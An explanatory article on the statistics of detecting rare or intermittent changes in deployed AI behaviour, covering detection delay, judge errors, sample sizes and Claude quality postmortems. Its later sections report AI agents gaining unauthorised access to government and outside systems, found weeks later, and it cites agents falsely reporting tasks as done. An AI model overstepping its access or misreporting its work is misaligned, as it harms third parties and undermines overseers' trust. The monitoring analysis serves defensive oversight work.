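# Detection delay and missed detections when AI behaviour changes rarely or intermittently

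## What a drift detector does and what makes a change rare or intermittent

A drift detector is a rule that compares a system's recent behaviour with a record of its normal behaviour, called the baseline, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. The statistics behind such rules, known as change detection, date from work on factory inspection in the 1950s. Watching a deployed AI system is an online change detection problem, because observations arrive one at a time and the rule has to decide from those seen so far. In the offline version, an analyst searches the whole record afterwards to find when the behaviour changed.

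Deployed language models change when providers update them or businesses fine-tune them (train them further for their own purposes). According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), anyone without access to a model's internals can detect these changes only through its behaviour. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists other causes of changed behaviour that don't alter the model itself: a different mix of users, new documents in the collection the system retrieves text from, altered tools, and a revised refusal policy. The US standards agency NIST calls monitoring after deployment a crucial practice, and in 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with practitioners on the obstacles to it.

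A change in behaviour can affect every output, affect only a few, or come and go. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the Claude models' responses in August and early September 2025.

### The monitoring chain

Monitoring starts with a sample of outputs, because grading takes money and reviewers' time. A judge, which may be a language model, a simpler classifier or a person, grades each output in the sample. In Xie's notation, the judge reduces the record of interaction $t$ (the prompt, the response and any later feedback from a user or tool) to one score, $Z_t$. The right score depends on the purpose. One operator may track whether answers are correct, while others may track how often the system refuses or how often users correct it.

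A single grade says little, so the detector combines many of them into a statistic $W_t$. The simplest is the pass rate over an observation window, the stretch of recent outputs from which the detector computes its statistic. The alarm comes at the first moment when the statistic exceeds a threshold $b$:

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\}$$

For a pass rate, $W_t$ would be the drop below the baseline rate, so that larger values mean worse behaviour. The operator chooses $b$ based on how the statistic fluctuates in normal operation. After an alarm, the operator may send outputs to human review, fall back on an older configuration or suspend a feature.

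The baseline has to account for normal variation, since language models give varying answers to the same request. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to measure that variation for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with tools. Testers run the agent repeatedly on the same task while holding the model version, configuration, tools and initial memory fixed. The spread of results shows how much variation to expect when nothing has changed.

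An operator can keep the baseline fixed or roll it forward over time. A rolling baseline adapts to harmless changes in the traffic, but it can also absorb the change the operator wants to find. Suppose a detector compares the last 7 days with the 30 days before them. If a lasting change goes unnoticed for 37 days, both periods contain only changed behaviour and the difference between them disappears. Song (2026) observes in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* that a detector may then miss the change permanently if it keeps no earlier evidence.

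Errors by the judge limit every later step of detection. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined false successes, runs in which an agent reports a task as done when it is not. When allowed to flag 10% of runs, the strongest language-model judge caught 13% of the false successes, compared with about 10% for flagging at random. A detector built on the structure of the runs caught 72% under the same limit, so the runs contained evidence of failure that the judge mostly missed.

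That result is compatible with *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which found that most of the measurement noise came from the randomness of the tested models and little from the AI scorer, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would. The two findings concern different errors, because a judge that overlooks one kind of failure every time adds hardly any noise but removes the signal. The noise estimate also comes from two small open models, which is weak evidence for a general rule. Song proves that in the limiting case, where the grades have the same distribution before and after a change, no detector that reads only the grades can detect the change more often than it raises false alarms, however many outputs it collects.

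The judge's verdicts can also change when the system's behaviour hasn't. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that verdicts shift when someone rewords the grading instructions without altering their meaning. An operator who edits those instructions therefore needs a new baseline, or the detector may raise an alarm because of a change in the judge.

### The example service

A hypothetical service makes the quantities concrete. Its operator grades 500 outputs a day, and in normal operation 80% of them pass. Then a change begins. The outputs that it touches pass only 40% of the time, and the rest pass at 80% as before. The affected share, written ε, is the fraction of outputs that the change touches while it is active. The overall pass rate is then a weighted average:

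$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 80\% + \varepsilon \times 40\% = 80\% - \varepsilon \times 40 \text{ percentage points}$$

An affected share of 1% brings the pass rate down to 79.6%, and an affected share of 10% brings it down to 76%.

| Affected share (ε) | Affected outputs per day | Expected passes per day | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0 | 400 | 80% |
| 1% | 5 | 398 | 79.6% |
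| 10% | 50 | 380 | 76% |
| 100% | 500 | 200 | 40% |

At 1%, the change affects five graded outputs a day. About four of those five would normally have passed, and now about two do. The operator's daily count of failures therefore rises from 100 to 102 on average, and a failed output may not show whether it is one of the usual 100 or one of the extra two. The change is severe for the people who receive the affected outputs, because their chance of an acceptable answer has halved. The 80% and 40% are the rates at which the judge passes outputs, so they already include the judge's mistakes.

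### False alarms, missed detections and delay

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. A missed detection, or false negative, is a real change for which the detector raises no alarm within a stated period. Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, from the start of a change to the alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that raising the detector's threshold makes false alarms rarer but the delay longer.

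For that reason, none of these figures means much alone. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five common detectors on 30 daily batches drawn from the reference data itself, so every alarm was false. The data were rows from a standard table of personal incomes, which are simpler than the outputs of a language model. One detector, the population stability index, compares two histograms and is popular in credit scoring. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 rows, on about 12 days with 150 rows, and on fewer than two with 200. A detector that alarms every day will catch any real change on the day it begins, but its operator will learn nothing from the alarms. Another of the five, maximum mean discrepancy, measures a distance between two samples. It hardly ever raised a false alarm in these tests, but it also missed nearly all the shifts that Singh injected.

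Statisticians state the tolerance for false alarms in several ways. The most common is the average run length, the mean time until a detector raises an alarm when no change ever occurs. Song adds two others: the probability of a false alarm before a given date, and the probability of one at any time. Many detectors meet a target for average run length but not a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. For example, a daily test with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each day has an average run length of 100 days. Its chance of at least one false alarm is 26% over 30 days, 97% over a year, and 100% over an unlimited period.

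This is why the definition of a false negative needs a time limit. Suppose the example service changes in a way that the judge cannot detect, so the grades are unaffected. The daily test will still eventually raise an alarm by chance, on average 100 days after onset, and without a time limit that alarm would be recorded as a detection with a long delay. With a 30-day limit, the same test misses the change 74% of the time and raises an alarm by chance the other 26%. A time limit works equally well for procedures that cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which may never raise an alarm at all.

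There is a practical reason for the limit too. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, contrast air pollution, which is worth detecting even after it has ended, with an attack, where an alarm that comes after the permitted delay counts as a complete miss. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, build the limit into the definition of success. If a change begins at observation $\gamma$ and the operator allows $\xi$ observations, the detector succeeds only when

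$$\gamma \le \tau < \gamma + \xi$$

and every alarm inside that interval counts equally. In the example service a seven-day limit makes $\xi$ equal to 3,500 graded outputs. An alarm on the ninth day is a miss under that limit, while under a 30-day limit it is a detection with a delay of about eight days. The same goes for power, the probability that a test detects a change of a given size. It equals one minus the false-negative rate, so it also has no definite value until someone states the period.

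### Three patterns of partial change

A change can be partial in several ways, and the differences matter because the overall pass rate may not reveal them.

In the simplest case, the change gives every request the same small chance of being affected, whatever its content and whenever it arrives. One misconfigured server among a hundred would have this effect if requests reached the servers at random. A user who repeats a failed request will usually get a normal answer, which makes the failure hard to reproduce.

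Other changes come in bursts, with normal behaviour in between. Sokolov and colleagues use the word "intermittent" for a change that lasts a finite and often short time. Tajer and Heydari allow several such episodes in one stream. In their illustration, three episodes begin at observations 50, 115 and 190 and last for 40, 35 and 60 observations, and neither the starting points nor the durations are known in advance. In a deployed system, a fault that appears only under heavy load would behave like this.

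A change may also affect only certain requests or users, such as requests in one language, requests involving one customer's documents, or requests containing a phrase that triggers the new behaviour. Anyone who sends such a request can reproduce the fault, but other users won't see it. "Intermittent" in the wider sense covers all three cases, since each leaves some of the output unchanged.

In the example service, they can look alike in the overall results. The operator grades 15,000 outputs over 30 days. Suppose that 150 of them are affected in each case, and that the confined change affects a kind of request that normally has the usual 80% pass rate.

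| Pattern | How the 150 affected outputs arise | Pass rate over 30 days | Where a larger drop is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, low rate | 5 a day, spread over all requests | 79.6% | Nowhere; each day averages 79.6% |
| Burst | 50 a day on three days | 79.6% | 76% on those three days |
| Confined to one kind of request | All 5 daily requests of that kind | 79.6% | 40% among those requests |

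The monthly figure is identical in all three rows, so it can't be used to tell the patterns apart. Richard and colleagues make the same point about agents, whose overall success rate can hide severe instability in particular places. Real cases can also combine the patterns, such as a burst that affects only one group of users.

Most detectors were designed to find a lasting change that affects every output. In the example service, that would be a fall from 80% to 40% that persists until somebody repairs it. The review *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) assumes throughout that a system stays in its changed state forever, and lists changes that end among the directions for future research. Ten years later, Sokolov and colleagues wrote that far fewer publications dealt with intermittent changes than with persistent ones. The assumption that changes last also appears in proposals for language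 models. Xie's workflow, for example, applies an online rule to find "persistent departures" from reference behaviour.

Assuming that a change persists is convenient because each further day then brings more evidence of the same kind, so a slow detector may still raise a genuine alarm, though late. The three patterns are hard to detect for different reasons. A random change at a steady 1% is persistent, and the classical theory applies to it, but the shift, from 80% to 79.6%, is very small. A burst ends, and further waiting then dilutes the evidence with normal outputs. A change confined to one kind of request is large and persistent among those requests, but a detector that tracks the overall average does not measure them separately.

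Research on concept drift, a neighbouring field, studies predictive models whose data change over time. It has long distinguished sudden drift, in which new behaviour replaces the old at once, from gradual drift, which is a kind of partial change. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) defines gradual drift as a period when old and new sources are both active and observations become increasingly likely to come from the new one. The data therefore alternate between two kinds of behaviour, which stay distinct and unchanged during the transition, according to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020). Žliobaitė notes that early observations from the new source are easily mistaken for random noise. The field also describes recurring drift, in which an old concept reappears after some interval (*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, 2026).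 Bursts fit that description fairly well.

A low-rate random change resembles gradual drift that has stopped near its beginning. In gradual drift, the affected share of the example service would climb from 1% towards 100% and the pass rate would fall from 79.6% to 40%, so the difference would keep growing even if a detector missed the start. If the affected share stays at 1%, the pass rate stays at 79.6% for as long as the fault lasts.

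## Recent cases in which intermittent changes were recognised late

Anthropic has twice published a detailed account of a decline in Claude's performance that users noticed before the company could explain it. For most of the faults, readers can distinguish the start, the first complaints, the investigation, the discovery of the cause and the fix, though several dates are missing.

### August and September 2025

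The earliest of the 2025 faults was a routing error. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, began going to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The routing error may not have caused those first complaints, since some users complain in any month and Anthropic does not give the complaints' exact dates.

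On 25 August a misconfiguration reached servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) that did not fit the context. Answers to English questions could therefore contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

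Another deployment, which Anthropic dates to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another, removed a workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a related problem. The workaround had been hiding a bug in the compiler that translates the model's code into instructions for TPUs. The bug therefore existed before the deployment, but it began to affect the model's behaviour only in August, when the model sometimes dropped the most probable next token.

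On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The routing error peaked during one hour on 31 August, when it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If the affected answers were as poor as those in the example service, an error affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the pass rate from 80% to 79.7%, a drop that a daily sample could hardly show. An error affecting 16% would lower it to 73.6%. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change, which looked ordinary.

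By late August the complaints had become frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. Engineers rolled back the misconfiguration behind the corrupted text on 2 September. On 4 September they deployed a fix for the routing error and rolled back the change behind the compiler fault for Haiku 3.5, a smaller model. They later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the compiler fault, and rolled back the change there on 12 September. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

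Anthropic's public notices, collected in *Model output quality* (2025), came late. On 9 September the company announced two faults and described both as resolved. It added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September, and its postmortem of 17 September described three faults.

The routing error affected a far larger share of users than of requests. Anthropic reports that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Heavy use explains much of the gap. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of encountering the error at least once.

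However, the requests were not independent, because the routing was "sticky". After one request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. A sample containing several requests from one conversation also holds less information than a sample of the same number of independent requests.

Anthropic's checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups, but the evaluations did not capture what users were describing. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it may still pass a test that grades only the final result. The company also attributes the delay to relying too heavily on noisy evaluations.

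The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the failing cases hard to examine. With the compiler fault, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

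These explanations fit the dates, but they come from the company, and outsiders cannot check the percentages. User complaints are also a poor substitute for measurement. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, someone who runs a consumer product built on a language model wrote that heavy users always report a decline, even when every available statistic contradicts them. Reports of a real fault are mixed in with these complaints, so the fault can take much longer to find.

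### March and April 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, and continuous evaluations on its production systems. Seven months later, on 23 April 2026, it published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces another decline in quality to three changes in the software around the model. Direct access through the API, the interface that developers' own programs use, was unaffected, so evaluations run through the API would not have detected the decline.

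On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. It made the change to shorten waiting times and told users about it. In its own tests, medium effort had given slightly weaker results. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and the company restored a higher default on 7 April. Although the cause was never hidden, Anthropic took about five weeks to accept that the trade-off was wrong.

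A second change, on 26 March, affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took "over a week" to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April. Work on it must therefore have begun by about 3 April, though the company gives no date for the start of that work or the discovery.

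Anthropic made the last change on 16 April, when it added length limits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or specify whether the drop is in percentage points, so outsiders cannot judge how much of it could be chance. The end date is also in some dispute. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays a Reddit user's finding that the instructions were still in the prompt after the announced withdrawal.

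The investigation had opened in early March, before two of the three changes existed. Complaints about the later faults therefore mixed with earlier ones, and together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied nothing was wrong and later attributed the problems to changes made for users' benefit.

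At least one outsider, Stella Laurenzo, had measurements. According to InfoQ, she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found a shift from researching a problem first towards editing code first. The symptoms match the causes Anthropic later named, although Anthropic did not verify every claim in her audit in its postmortem.

The table sets out the dates for all six changes.

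| Change | Start | First reports | Investigation | Cause found | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 Aug 2025 | Early August, if related | Late August | No date given | 4 Sept; on all platforms by 18 Sept |
| Corrupted text | 25 Aug 2025 | No date given | Late August | By 2 Sept | 2 Sept |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 Aug 2025 | No date given | Late August | By 12 Sept | 4 Sept (Haiku 3.5); 12 Sept (Opus 3) |
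| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | "Soon after" | Early March | Known from the start | 7 April |
| Lost reasoning after idle time | 26 March 2026 | No date given | Already open | No date given | 10 April |
| Length limits | 16 April 2026 | No date given | Already open | By 20 April | 20 April |

The changes lasted between 4 days (the length limits) and 34 days (the lower reasoning effort) before they were fixed, and the routing error lasted 30. Anthropic does not describe any automatic alarm for them, so these figures are not detection delays in the strict sense. The closest equivalent is the period of about three weeks between the start of the routing error and the opening of the 2025 investigation.

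### An independent daily tracker

The 2025 postmortem prompted MarginLab, a company with no ties to the model developers, to start testing Claude Code every day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that each day's test runs 50 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark through the same tool that customers use. The tracker treats a change in the pass rate as statistically significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 13.8 percentage points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks, or 2.3 points for four weeks' 1,400 tasks.

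A textbook calculation gives similar values. For a pass rate near 50%, chance alone keeps 95% of daily results within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 13.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

of the true rate. The same formula gives 5.2 points for a week and 2.6 for four weeks, somewhat wider than the tracker's own figures. Even a real fall exactly as large as the threshold would cross it only about half the time.

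The length limits of April 2026 lasted four days, long enough for the tracker to run 200 tasks. The detection threshold for that many tasks is about 7 points, so a fall of 3 points would probably have gone unnoticed, even if the tracker's tasks were affected as much as those in Anthropic's evaluation. The lower reasoning effort lasted long enough for 1,700 tasks, so a similar fall would have had a fair chance of appearing in the monthly figure, but only towards the end of that period.

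Readers raised the problem of sample size early in 2026. In the discussion copied by frontpage, one pointed out that the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over the preceding month. A co-author of SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same type, replied that much of the movement could come from running only 50 tasks once a day, and that even overloaded servers could affect the score. The co-author recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the results. That would take 1,500 to 3,000 runs a day, 30 to 60 times as many, and by the formula above would narrow the daily threshold to between 1.8 and 2.5 points.

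### Single acts by agents

Several cases from 2026 involve individual unauthorised acts by agents that were so rare that the companies running the agents took weeks or months to find them. These cases are not drift in the usual sense, because a single act hardly alters an average and the model may not have changed at all.

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A retrospective review of billions of agent runs uncovered the incident. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to documents tabled in parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare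 portal in June* (2026) links the review to the attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI notified the Australian agency by email on 10 September, and staff read the message the next day. Press reports give the delay as 84 days, but this includes about 54 days before OpenAI found the incident and another 30 before it told anyone in Australia. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first period. The agency had not noticed the access either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

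*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything themselves.

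The records had therefore been available for about three months or more, and finding the incidents took two days once someone searched them. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 500 runs, the number sampled each day in the example service, would have had a 2% chance of including at least one of them.

More cases emerged as more people looked for them. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that OpenAI's continuing review found unexpected agent activity on US government sites, which the company disclosed on 25 September. Transluce, an independent research lab, found additional activity aimed at other agencies, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI.

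The published cases include only faults that somebody eventually found. A fault that a later update removed before anyone noticed it has no postmortem or recorded delay, and a company may also find a fault and not publish it. The delays in these cases therefore cannot be used to estimate the typical delay or how many changes went undetected.

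## How the affected share determines what is missed

The routing error of August 2025 grew twentyfold, from 0.8% of requests to 16%. A detector that tracks an average would need about 400 times as many graded outputs to detect the error at 0.8% as at 16%. The difference between 20 and 400 follows from a simple model of partial change.

Let $P_{\text{old}}$ be the distribution of outputs in normal operation and $P_{\text{new}}$ the distribution of affected outputs. While the change is active, each output in a random sample comes from $P_{\text{new}}$ with probability ε and from $P_{\text{old}}$ otherwise. The operator therefore sees a mixture:

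$$P_{\text{after}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon\,P_{\text{new}}$$

How much a small ε weakens a detector depends on what the detector measures. Averaging all the grades is much less efficient than looking for something that occurs only in affected outputs.

### Detecting a shift in an average

Suppose that normal outputs have a mean grade of $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and affected outputs a mean grade of $\mu_{\text{new}}$. The mean of the mixture is

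$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon\,\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon d, \qquad d = \mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}}$$

The average therefore falls by ε times $d$, the effect per affected output. In the example service, $d$ is 40 percentage points, so an affected share of 1% lowers the average by 0.4 points. The average would fall by the same amount if 10% of outputs became 4 points worse, or if every output became 0.4 points worse.

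The detector has to find this fall among chance fluctuations. The average of $n$ independent grades has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where σ is the standard deviation of a single grade. For pass-or-fail grades with an 80% pass rate, σ is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$. Suppose that the operator tests once, after $n$ outputs, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The threshold then lies 1.6449 standard errors below the baseline. To cross it with 80% probability, the true mean must lie another 0.8416 standard errors lower. Setting the fall equal to the sum of these distances gives the sample size:

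$$\varepsilon d = \frac{2.4865\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \left(\frac{2.4865\,\sigma}{\varepsilon d}\right)^2$$

At an affected share of 1%, this comes to about 61,800 graded outputs, which takes 124 days at 500 a day. At 10%, it comes to about 620, which takes just over a day. Because ε is squared in the denominator, an affected share one tenth as large requires a sample 100 times as large.

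The formula also assumes that the operator knows the baseline exactly. If the baseline comes from the previous 30 days, or 15,000 outputs, it has a standard error of 0.33 points, almost as large as the fall. The test then has at most about a 34% chance of detecting the fall, however many new outputs the operator grades. Detecting a small change therefore requires a long baseline as well as a long wait. Testing every day instead of once also changes the false-alarm rate, a problem for detectors that accumulate evidence.

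### Detecting a mark

In a more favourable case, each affected output carries a mark that never occurs in normal operation. Thai characters in answers to English questions come close to this, although the 2025 fault produced them only occasionally. If the judge recognises the mark without error, one marked output is enough to reveal the change. A random output lacks the mark with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the chance that all $n$ outputs lack it is

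$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

For 80% power, this chance must be at most 20%, which requires $n \ge \ln 0.2 / \ln(1-\varepsilon)$, or about $1.61/\varepsilon$. At an affected share of 1%, the operator needs 161 outputs, which take about eight hours to grade in the example service. The required sample now grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, so it is ten times as large when the affected share is one tenth as large.

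The difference comes from the ordinary failures, which happen even without the change. A change that affects 1% of 61,800 outputs alters 618 of them and causes about 247 extra failures. These add to about 12,360 ordinary failures, a number that typically varies by about 99 through chance alone. A perfect mark appears only on affected outputs, so there are no ordinary cases to confuse them with.

### What a sample without failures establishes

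The same formula shows how little an operator can conclude from seeing no marked outputs. If a behaviour has probability $p$ on each output, $n$ outputs contain no example of it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how common a behaviour could be when no sampled output has shown it. If all n outputs are clean, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a day with 500 clean outputs, that limit is 0.6%, and after a week with 3,500, it is nearly 0.09%.

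For small samples, the exact formula gives a slightly lower limit than $3/n$. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation system raised no false detections on 20 components in a test without faults. The exact upper limit is 13.9%, compared with 15% from the rule of three. A finer breakdown of the same test, with no events in 54 cases, gives an exact limit of 5.4%. The system passed because the test plan had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, but it could have failed under a stricter one.

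A clean result can still be useful evidence when the rate in question is not too low. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), 299 prompts are enough to leave less than a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a system with a 1% harm rate. The paper also calculates that 138 clean prompts double the odds in favour of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate, and that 458 multiply them by ten. AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for all three.

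These calculations need a known number of independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers' published results often count other things. One OpenAI result concerns repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks and allows 30 attempts at each. A 0% reported without a denominator might even be a small number rounded down. Judge errors further weaken any conclusion drawn from a sample with no flags. If the judge recognises only half of the failures, such a sample is compatible with a failure rate twice as high as the rule of three suggests.

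### How judge errors change the calculation

Real judges miss some affected outputs and flag some normal ones. Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it flags an affected output, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the probability that it flags a normal one. The share of outputs that the judge flags is then

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)f + \varepsilon s = f + \varepsilon(s-f)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same relationship in terms of sensitivity ($s$) and specificity ($1-f$). The pass rate is a special case in which the flag is a failing grade. If affected outputs fail 60% of the time and normal ones 20%, then $s$ is 60% and $f$ is 20%. A mark that identifies affected outputs perfectly has $s = 100\%$ and $f = 0$, and most detectors fall between these two cases.

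Suppose the operator has a judge for this particular fault, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. At an affected share of 1%, the flagged rate rises from 1% to 1.89%. The relative increase is large enough that the noise before and after the change differs, so the sample-size formula needs a separate term for each:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.6449\sqrt{f(1-f)} + 0.8416\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{\varepsilon(s-f)}\right)^2$$

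This gives roughly 980 outputs, or two days of grading. The table compares the three methods at 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Affected share (ε) | Overall pass rate | Judge with 90% sensitivity and 1% false positives | Perfect mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 620 (about a day) | about 30 | 16 |
| 1% | 61,800 (124 days) | 980 (2 days) | 161 (8 hours) |
| 0.1% | 6.2 million (34 years) | 79,500 (159 days) | 1,609 (3 days) |

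The figure of 30 comes from an exact binomial calculation, because the approximation fails for such small samples. The middle column shows that an imperfect judge performs almost like a perfect mark when the affected share is well above the judge's false-positive rate. It loses this advantage when the share is well below that rate, because real flags are then hard to detect among the false ones, and the required sample again grows as 1/ε².

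For rare changes, reducing false positives therefore helps more than raising sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would cut the sample needed at ε = 1% from about 980 to about 810, while reducing the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut it to about 300.

An operator who wants to estimate the affected share can solve the judge formula for ε:

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \frac{\hat{q} - f}{s - f}$$

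This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It assumes that the judge does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and estimates the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of outputs with known correct labels. If $s$ is only slightly larger than $f$, the denominator is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply.

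The correction removes bias but does not make a change easier to detect. With fixed error rates, it subtracts one constant and divides by another, which rescales the change and the noise equally. Uncertainty about the error rates can make detection harder. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier that recognised 61 of 70 positive cases and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 negative ones, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. When the flagged rate fell below 3.2%, the study set the corrected estimate to zero. But three errors in 94 cases are compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from under 1% to about 9%, and that range is far wider than the effect of a 1% change.

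A detector that compares flagged rates over time avoids part of this problem because it can measure the normal flagged rate directly, without a separate estimate of $f$. But it still needs $f$ to stay constant. In the example, a 0.89-point increase in the judge's false-positive rate would look the same as the 1% change.

### Grading only part of the traffic

All these sample sizes count graded outputs, so the delay in days depends on how much the operator grades. If the service delivers $N$ outputs a day and the operator grades a random share $g$ of them, collecting a sample of $n$ takes

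$$\frac{n}{gN} \text{ days}$$

Suppose the example service delivers 10,000 outputs a day and the operator grades 500 of them, or 5%. Detecting the 1% change in the pass rate takes 124 days. It would take about six days if the operator graded every output, and more than three years if the operator graded 50 a day. Users receive 100 affected outputs a day, so they will have received about 12,400 by the end of the 124 days, compared with about 200 in the two days that the specialised judge needs.

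A sample may miss a short fault entirely. If a fault affects ten outputs and then stops, grading 5% of the traffic leaves a 60% chance that none of the ten is in the sample.

A cheap but inaccurate judge can therefore detect a change sooner than an accurate but expensive one. A classifier with a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5% needs about 14,900 outputs to detect the 1% change, 15 times as many as the better judge. If it is cheap enough to run on all 10,000 outputs a day, it reaches that number in a day and a half, while the better judge, at 500 outputs a day, takes about two days. However, its error rates would have to stay steady, because a rise of less than half a percentage point in its false-positive rate would have the same effect as the change.

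The cheap classifier would also produce many more false flags. The share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{s\varepsilon}{s\varepsilon + f(1-\varepsilon)}$$

When the affected share is 10%, 91% of the better judge's flags are real. This falls to 48% at an affected share of 1% and 8% at 0.1%. At an affected share of 1%, 9% of the cheap classifier's flags are real, or about 50 of its 545 daily flags.

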